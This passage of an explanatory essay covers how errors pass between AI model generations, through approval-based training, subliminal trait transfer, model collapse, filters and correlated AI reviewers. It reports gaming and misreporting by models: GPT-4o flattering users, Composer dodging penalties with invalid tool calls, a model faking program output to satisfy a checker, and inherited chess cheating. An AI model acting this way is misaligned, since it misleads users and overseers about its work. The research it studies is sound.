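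The closest public case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure.

The update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the problem worse. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who calls any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

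This supports the middle of Mitchell and colleagues' loop, in which training on approval produces work that people like but that serves them badly. It doesn't support the beginning, because OpenAI's account does not mention tired reviewers, and the feedback came from customers using the chatbot rather than staff responsible for checking it. Those customers may have been alert and simply enjoyed the praise. The loop also didn't repeat, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

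The case also shows that human reviewers can notice signs of a problem without stopping a release. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

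According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, OpenAI dropped a model planned for October 2026 because it had become worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. Both faults would make a user's approval less informative, though Pearl does not trace them to training on approvals.

Some companies now train their models on users' reactions several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer on programmers' responses to its work. Cursor can have a new version ready every five hours. In one comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

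Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it did not write. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward.

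Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, because people who need working code are stricter than a simulated test. That is a fair point about faults that users notice, but users also keep edits with hidden bugs. At the time of the post, they typically responded within an hour of an edit, whereas a bug may take weeks to surface. A developer who relies on approvals therefore needs to check them against a separate measure of correctness, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

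### Scores from another model

Developers can avoid relying on tired human reviewers by having a model score the answers. The scoring model's faults may then pass to the model being trained, even if that model is never given any text the scoring model wrote.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this with a judge that had an irrelevant preference, such as a love of elephants. The student wrote eight lists of invented words or of numbers for each prompt, and the judge scored them. Training then made the student more likely to write lists like those that had scored above the average for their prompt. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. To isolate the effect, Kim and Choi trained a second copy of the student with a judge that preferred a different animal, and compared the two.

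The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair, two of which were excluded because their lists failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference measurably shifted towards the judge's animal. The judges had slightly favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, or numbers of a certain size. A judge's preference for elephants could therefore affect how it scored a list of numbers, even though a person reading the list would have seen nothing wrong with it.

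The effects were small. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically shifted by about 7%, and the students' choices of animal barely changed. The students were also very small by current standards, with one to two billion parameters. But when Kim and Choi used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies showed up in the students' answers.

They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so a developer could reduce this risk by choosing an unrelated judge. Kim and Choi found that measuring the judge's scores before training helped predict where a trait would transfer.

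Ordinary favouritism seems to be a smaller problem, at least in newer models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of whether models mark work higher when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, often to get a smaller, cheaper model with similar abilities. They can read those outputs first and remove the bad ones, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this may not be enough. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that referred to the trait, and trained a student on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often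 than before the training. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

Cloud and colleagues also trained teacher models to behave badly in general. These models passed on this more worrying trait through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The student and teacher normally have to start from the same base model, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose the teacher differs from the base by a small change Δ in its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its outputs then differ from the base model's by roughly JΔ, where J describes how each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small training step to reduce this difference changes its own parameters by

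η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is η‖JΔ‖². This can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher and normally brings it closer, whatever the outputs are about. A student with a different base has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But in practice, teacher and student models often share a base, for instance when a company uses one version of a model to write the fine-tuning data for the next.

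Later studies tested how much filtering such a trait can survive. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins reworded ordinary sentences that had nothing to do with animals. An AI judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed hints of the trait. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points compared with a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. It rose by 18 points even when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect varied a lot between animals. It was 11 points for eagles, under 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

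More complicated behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned only from the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students acquired these traits only partly, and some of the experiments needed special training methods to get a strong effect.

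In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on context. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as during training, but in only 12.9% without them, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

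This is consistent with the derivation, which gives the direction of one small step but not how far the student moves or whether its behaviour changes. But it limits what anyone can conclude about the largest models, because the students in *Beyond Owls* were also trained with LoRA. A separate question is whether an inherited trait grows when the student becomes a teacher. In the closest earlier experiment that *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) discusses, the traits faded or held steady.

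Faults are easier to filter out when they are visible in the data. A careful reader could in principle find the goblins, the false shop hours or the wrongful refusals, because each appears in the text. But a teacher model's general tendency to cheat may leave no readable trace in the numbers it generates, so a developer could read every example and still miss it. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote which data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

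Testing the teacher helps only if someone thinks of the right test. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a more targeted filter from earlier work. That work found that the transfer depends mostly on the rare places where teachers with different traits would choose different next words or digits. Leaving those places out of training removes most of the effect, but a developer has to know the trait to find them.

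Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, tried to remove that requirement. They had one teacher write datasets for several tasks, trained a separate copy of the base model on each, and compared how the copies' parameters changed. Skills differ from task to task, but a trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should change all the copies in much the same way. The method looks for the most consistent change. Researchers can then exaggerate that change to see what trait it produces, or subtract it.

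In tests with animal preferences, this method recovered the traits and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. But it assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks. The insurer's habit of refusing patients who live alone is part of the job the model is learning, so the method may not reliably separate it from legitimate skill.

### Faults in the training software

Errors can also enter through the programs that select the data, run the training and compute the rewards. The model can then learn the wrong thing even if every example is sound. Anthropic, for example, accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the reward code.

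Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set them up. In simulations, they helped users buy stolen identities and gave advice on making explosives. Anthropic investigated and found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful instructions of this sort. The company does not think this was the only cause, and fixing the behaviour took several changes to training.

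Filtering the training data could not have caught this mistake, because the problem was missing data. A program that compares the datasets in use with a list of those the developers intended to use would catch it, if the list is correct. Anthropic found the mistake by testing the model's behavior, which works for any fault the testers think to look for.

Anthropic does not say that AI contributed to the omission, and neither company attributes its reward problems to code written by a model. It is therefore an inference that a model's programming errors end up in its successor, though a reasonable one now that AI writes most of the new code at the leading developers. Such errors could affect a successor even if it had a different base model and used no synthetic data. AI can also help find them, as Codex did when it compared the answers that led OpenAI to the goblin reward.

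## When errors grow from one model to the next, and when they fade

Once an error has reached a successor model, it can die out in later generations, stay at about the same level or spread. The outcome depends on how readily each model learns the error and how often someone removes it before the next round of training.

### A simple model

A short formula shows how these quantities interact. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Let e be a model's error rate and n the new errors that each generation adds for reasons of its own. Let c be the share of errors that people or programs catch before training, and r how strongly the next model reproduces the errors left in its data. Then

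e(next) = n + r(1 − c)e.

For the invented insurer, whether r is above or below 1 depends on how the 1,900 uncaught errors a month are distributed. If they are scattered, r is close to 0. If they all concern the 2,500 patients who live alone, the next model may refuse all 2,500, which would make r about 1.3.

When r(1 − c) is below 1, the error rate settles at

n / (1 − r(1 − c)).

When r(1 − c) is 1 or more, errors keep growing until the formula no longer holds. The growth has to stop eventually because an error rate cannot exceed 100%; for example, a model that already refuses everyone in a group cannot refuse more of them.

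Suppose each generation adds new errors in 1% of outputs. With r = 1.2 and half of all errors caught before training, the error rate settles at 2.5%. If the company then catches only 10%, the rate rises to 3.7%, 5.0%, 6.4%, 7.9% and 9.5% over the next five generations. Each step is only slightly bigger than the one before, so a manager who compares each version with the last would see no sudden jump. With r = 0.8, the rate settles at 5% even if nobody checks.

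Errors therefore do not compound automatically. At r = 1.2, catching just over a sixth of them is enough to stop the growth. At r = 0.8, no checking is needed to stop it, although 5% may still be far too many. The formula doesn't give the value of r, which varies with the kind of error and the training method. Experiments, mostly with small models, give some idea of it.

### Models trained on their own output

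The best-known experiments included no checking. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. The model then went through the articles in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote the next 64 tokens for each block. They trained the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process.

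Later generations were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. In the paper's most quoted example, the models continued a passage about medieval church towers. The first model wrote about revival architecture, and the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. But the first model's text was already poor, since it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century.

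Rare cases disappear first, and chance alone can remove them. Suppose one insurance file in 2,000 involves an unusual condition, and a model trains on 1,000 files that its predecessor generated. There is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 involves the condition. If none does, a model trained only on those files will not generate such a case, and its successors will have no examples to learn from. In the simplest mathematical version, this continues until only one kind of case is left, though that can take a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated the speed of this loss for some basic distributions and found that it is slow when each generation trains on many samples.

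Shumailov and colleagues called this degradation model collapse, and newspapers soon reported that AI was poisoning itself. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. For example, two research groups disagreed about a graph in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the model had got worse, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because it had stopped getting worse.

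Even the Wikipedia experiment did not end in collapse by the second standard. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the paper, the models' error measure rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic but take the loss of rare cases seriously. That loss matters more to an insurer than the average error, because a small audit is also most likely to miss patients with unusual conditions.

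### What keeping the original data does

Many of the alarming results assume that developers throw away their old data after each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

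Replacing the earlier stories with synthetic ones made each generation of models worse at predicting the originals. Keeping the earlier stories and adding the synthetic ones left the models equally good or slightly better. Part of that benefit came from having more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested replacement with larger and larger sets of purely synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, but more slowly.

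Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, shows why. Each new dataset contains some random error. If it replaces the old data, its error counts in full, and the squared errors add up as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. If the developer keeps everything, the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the training data. Its error shifts the result by about 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total is then

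1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) discusses this limit. However many generations follow, the error due to training stays below about 1.645 times that of the first model. Discarding the originals but generating ever larger synthetic datasets gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows slowly without limit. After 100 generations, the three totals are 100 for replacing the data, 5.2 for larger synthetic datasets and 1.6 for keeping everything.

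Keeping the original data limits the damage but does not necessarily prevent it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. Even when the researchers kept all the earlier data, the models still got worse, though much more slowly, and stopped generating details such as glasses. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that a mixture of real and synthetic data generally gives worse results than the same amount of real data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the limit of 1.645, since an error can be bounded and still be higher than with real data alone.

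The proofs that models can avoid collapse also depend on conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that keeping all the data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructed artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train only on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources.

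The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 stays small because each generation's error is random and unrelated to earlier errors. If every generation of the insurer's model wrongly refuses patients who live alone, each new batch of decisions repeats the mistake, and adding more batches does not dilute it. The old files, from the years when nurses decided every case, would help only to the extent that the nurses were right and the insurer's rules have not changed since.

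### Filtering synthetic data

Developers can also remove bad examples before training, which raises c in the formula. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* on a mathematical task, calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space). Their model generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, and it often produced a good answer but rated a worse one as more likely. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one candidate was within 1% of the correct answer, but the candidate the model rated most likely was that close for only 19.2%.

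Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. Even with 10 million unfiltered synthetic examples, 50 times the original training set, the new model was worse than the first. Accuracy nearly doubled when they kept only answers within 1% of the truth.

A filter doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a share p of the examples is wrong, and the filter lets through a share φ of the correct ones and ψ of the wrong ones. For a question with two possible answers, correct examples remain in the majority as long as (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means

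p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues proved that in their mathematical setting, with unlimited data, a model becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong examples in its training data, measured before any filtering, is below a threshold, and learns the opposite of the truth if the share is above it. With no filter, the threshold is 50%. A filter that keeps every correct example and half the wrong ones raises it to 67%.

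The insurer's error rate is below this threshold overall, at 1.9%, but well above it for patients who live alone, at 76%. For correct decisions to outnumber wrong ones in that group, a filter that keeps all the correct ones would have to remove more than 68% of the wrong ones. If a filter removed 95% of wrong decisions everywhere else but none in this group, its average removal rate would be impressive, but the next model would still learn to refuse these patients.

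Letting wrong examples through seems to be worse than throwing away good ones. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model learned from its own computer programs that a filter had accepted. The researchers kept the number of training examples the same and varied the filter's mistakes. Losing three quarters of the correct programs changed the next model's success rate by only 0.03 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A 25% dose of wrongly accepted programs lowered it by 1.58 points. This finding may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where a filter that rejects a correct program teaches the model to avoid it.

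A stricter filter can backfire too. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied a filter that compares each answer with the truth and accepts those within a set tolerance. If the tolerance is tight enough compared with the randomness in the model's answers, and training updates the whole model, the inherited error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. But a tighter tolerance leaves fewer examples to learn from, and when the model's own error is large, the filter mostly keeps cases the model already got right. If the insurer deleted every wrong decision about patients who live alone, the next model would have 600 examples a month from that group instead of 2,500.

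### Random errors and systematic ones

Filters make mistakes of their own. A successor can tolerate a surprising number of them if they fall at random, as research on reinforcement learning shows. In that research, a checking program usually gives the model a reward of 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. If the checker wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, a good answer earns 1 − b on average and a bad one earns a. The difference is

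J = 1 − a − b.

As long as J is above zero, good answers receive higher rewards on average than bad ones, so training still improves the model, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Other models were less robust to reversed rewards, and one from Meta's Llama family collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

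*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that errors in real datasets are often systematic rather than random. It also gives a reason to distrust some results in which models seem to learn from bad data, because the data may have contained more correct answers than anyone realised. Gupta and Joshi report that when the researchers built a training set from answers they believed to be wrong, 16.4% of those answers were correct.

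Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on long sums with a checker that was always right, except that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. With a faultless checker, one model solved 85.6% of the sums after training. When the word was "Certainly", its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. It had learned to open with the word and then do the sum properly, but once every answer earned the reward, training could no longer improve it. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote what looked like a Python program and made up its output.

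The checker's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. In another version, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the model levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then made the checker stricter by having it accept near misses on one side only. It made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the remaining mistakes all pushed them in the same direction.

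Wrong rejections did much less harm in these experiments. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Using a faultless checker at every tenth training step repaired most of the damage where the model had levelled off, but "python" still led to collapse unless the faultless checker was used at every second step.

Over several generations, a filter with a consistent bias pulls the model towards the answers the filter favours. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, the first model's estimate is 106, and the filter favours answers near 98. If each round of training halves the distance to 98, the next four estimates are 102, 100, 99 and 98.5. The model's error falls from 6 to 2 to 0, then rises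 towards 2. Scoring the models with the filter would not reveal this rise, because each estimate is closer to 98 than the last.

In this example the final model is still better than the first, as often happens in practice. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own best images, selected by a filter trained on 60,000 real ones. The model reached 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker filters, the improvement stopped early or reversed. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall in the performance of a language model trained on its own filtered solutions to mathematics problems, when the number of solutions stayed the same in every round.

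A single value of c in the formula can't represent this difference between errors. Suppose again that r is 1.2 and each generation adds new errors in 1% of outputs. The filter can recognise four fifths of the new errors. It catches 90% of those and none of the rest, which averages to 72%, so the formula predicts that the error rate will settle at 1.5%. But the recognisable errors settle at 0.9%, while the others grow from 0.2% to 2.0% in five generations and keep growing. If r were 0.8 for the errors the filter can't recognise, they would settle at 1%.

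### A dashboard that stayed at 3%

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures the gap between what a filter reports and what users receive. It studies a common cost-saving setup in which a cheap model answers every question and a second model checks the answers. If the checker rejects an answer, a stronger model supplies a new one, which also becomes a training example for the cheap model. A wrong answer that the checker accepts goes to the user, and no correction enters the training data.

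The questions were school mathematics problems with known solutions, which the checker could not see. The share of delivered answers that were wrong ranged from 14% to 32% across rounds, but judging by the checker's verdicts, it was about 3% in every round. A company that relied on the checker would have missed both the high error rate and its increase.

The cheap model got worse because training on the corrections damaged it, apparently by disrupting the format of its answers, so this result does not show that hidden errors multiply. Without that training, the model stayed at about 13%. The experiment used only one training run, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

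Rajput and colleagues used a simulation with a much simpler model to see what happens when training does help. With no training, 33% of the answers that reached users were wrong. Training on the checker's corrections lowered this share to 25%, where it stayed, while the checker's own figure was about 5%. When the model also trained on its accepted answers as if they were all correct, the share was 30%, still below the starting level. With a perfect checker that gave feedback on every answer, it fell to zero.

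In the simulation, the errors that the checker missed persisted without growing. Some even disappeared (r was below 1 in the formula), because what the model learned from other corrections also helped it with cases the checker could not judge. There is therefore better evidence that filters preserve the errors they share than that such errors grow with each generation.

Another result suggests that filtering may get harder as models improve. Rajput and colleagues kept the checker fixed and found that it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model they tried and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were more convincing. If a company keeps its old filter while its models improve, c may therefore fall even if the company never decides to check less.

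### Why models have kept improving

Language models have become far more capable while developers have trained them on large amounts of synthetic data, which is strong evidence that synthetic data doesn't ruin models by itself. Sometimes it works better than human data. In a news summarisation test by Feng and colleagues, a model trained on the best eighth of its predecessor's summaries outperformed one trained on the full set of human-written summaries, although choosing that eighth relied on comparing each summary with a human-written one.

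The formula can account for the improvement in two ways. Better methods and more computing power reduce n, and when r(1 − c) is below 1, cutting n by 80% eventually cuts the error rate by 80%. Developers also keep c high wherever they have a reliable outside check. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) contrasts models that recycle their own output, which tend to reinforce their errors, with models that learn to write mathematical proofs, which do very well. A program called Lean checks every step of those proofs, so a faulty proof cannot pass. But Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem someone meant to solve.

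Better test scores show little about errors that the tests do not cover. Developers compare versions of a model on the skills they measure and fix or discard versions that do badly, but no similar process removes faults that nobody measures. Even a fault that anyone could see, the frequent mention of goblins by OpenAI's models, became more common while the models were improving.

An average can also improve while one group does worse. Suppose an old version of the insurer's model makes 4,000 wrong decisions in 100,000, including 1,900 about the 2,500 patients who live alone. A new version wrongly refuses all 2,500 but makes only 100 mistakes elsewhere. A fair test of overall accuracy would show a real improvement, with the error rate falling from 4% to 2.6%. For the patients who live alone, the error rate has risen from 76% to 100%. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes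 a related effect in models trained repeatedly on their own output. Their standard test results stayed stable at first, while the variety of their predictions was already shrinking.

None of this is evidence that unmeasured errors are growing in commercial models. Skills tend to improve together, so a model that gets better at reading medical notes for one purpose will probably read them better for others, as in the simulation by Rajput and colleagues. Most of the experiments on systematic errors also used small models and mistakes that the researchers had planted. To find out whether a particular error is growing, a developer has to test several generations of a model against the same set of correct answers, and those answers must come from neither the model nor its filter.

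## Whether AI reviewers can replace human ones

Organisations that can't afford to have people read everything can have a second AI model do the reading. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey by the research company GWI that found business leaders in the UK using one AI to fact-check another. In the same survey, 56% said they had based an important decision on AI output that proved false or misleading. The published figures don't separate leaders who had cross-checked the output from those who hadn't, so they don't show how well cross-checking works.

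### What an AI reviewer does better

An AI reviewer at the invented insurer could read every file, and read the last one of the day as carefully as the first. Anthropic's classifier similarly blocked 89% of the planted commands no matter how long the session lasted.

An AI check is also cheap enough to keep when errors become rare. Suppose it costs five cents per decision and catches 90% of errors, each of which would cost $1,000. By Deming's rule, it pays for itself as long as the insurer's model is wrong more than about once in 18,000 decisions. If a nurse caught just as many errors at $5 per check, the model would have to be wrong more than about once in 180 decisions for her checks to pay for themselves.

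AI reviewers can find faults that skilled people missed. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they become part of the company's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that if this reviewer had read every change, it would have found about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. All of these bugs had got past the checks Anthropic had at the time, so they were hard to find, and a third is a better result than it sounds. But the sample excludes bugs that people caught, some of which Claude might have missed, so it doesn't show which reviewer is better overall. The figure also doesn't account for false alarms, and engineers who get too many of those stop reading the warnings.

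Models are also good at recognising cheating in code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming tasks that were easy to cheat on and compared several ways of detecting the cheating. An AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

A common compromise is to let the AI advise and a person decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

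Overall, people and AI working together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better together than either did alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two of the tasks they reviewed show the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who do little better than guessing overrule it in the wrong places. If an AI reviewer becomes clearly better than the insurer's nurses at judging ordinary files, letting the nurses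 overrule it on any file could therefore harm patients.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models, and in more than 95% of the combinations the AI advised and a person decided. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. They showed a small gain (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could be due to chance. An employer also has to know whether people or AI do the task better before it can drop the other, and it can only find out by comparing both with correct answers.

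Later work in medicine supports a different way of keeping people involved. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because people and models made different errors that partly cancelled out. When diagnoses are pooled, no single person has to decide when to overrule the AI, which is the step that went wrong with the hotel reviews. But pooling still requires paying people to judge each case, which an organisation replacing its reviewers hopes to avoid.

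### Proofs that a program can check

The strongest case for doing without human reviewers comes from mathematics. Lean, a proof-checking program, has a small core that does the final check of every step. A mathematician who trusts that core does not have to read a proof of several thousand lines, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Somebody still has to read the statement that the proof establishes and the definitions it uses. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula with a minus sign can mean something different from the same formula on paper. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which a checking program accepted proofs of statements that no longer meant what the researchers intended. By the program's count, the agents had solved all 34 remaining problems.

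Reading a statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof, so people can concentrate on the statement, which needs their judgement. Few other kinds of work divide so clearly into a part that a program can check and a part that needs human judgement. A program could check that the insurer's model applied the current coverage rule, but no formal rule determines whether a patient can manage the stairs.

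### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Where no mechanical check exists, an organisation might add a second reviewer to try to make AI review more reliable. Suppose the insurer's model gets 2,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, and two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the errors. The first reviewer misses 200. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, 20 of those also get past the second. But if the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 120 wrong decisions get through, six times as many. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal this overlap, since each still catches 90% of all errors.

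A nurse who catches only half the errors would still be a better second reviewer than this and would leave 100 errors uncaught, provided the nurse's misses were unrelated to the first reviewer's. People's misses are not always independent. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were less likely to stop the commands that the classifier had missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public rankings, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models in the larger set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if models picked wrong options at random. In the smaller set, the figure was 60%, compared with an expected 33%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection,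 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even students taking an exam would choose the same wrong answers more often than if they picked at random. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than a comparison with random picking. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

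Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, counts only the agreement beyond that:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65%, of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a near-tie doesn't count as a firm choice.

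Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models. Harder questions explained little of the trend, but errors in the answer key might explain some of it. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. If the trend is real, AI reviewers become less independent of the models they check as models improve, while people start to depend on those reviewers more.

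### Nine judges worth two votes

Studies from 2026 have mostly confirmed that AI judges share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

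effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

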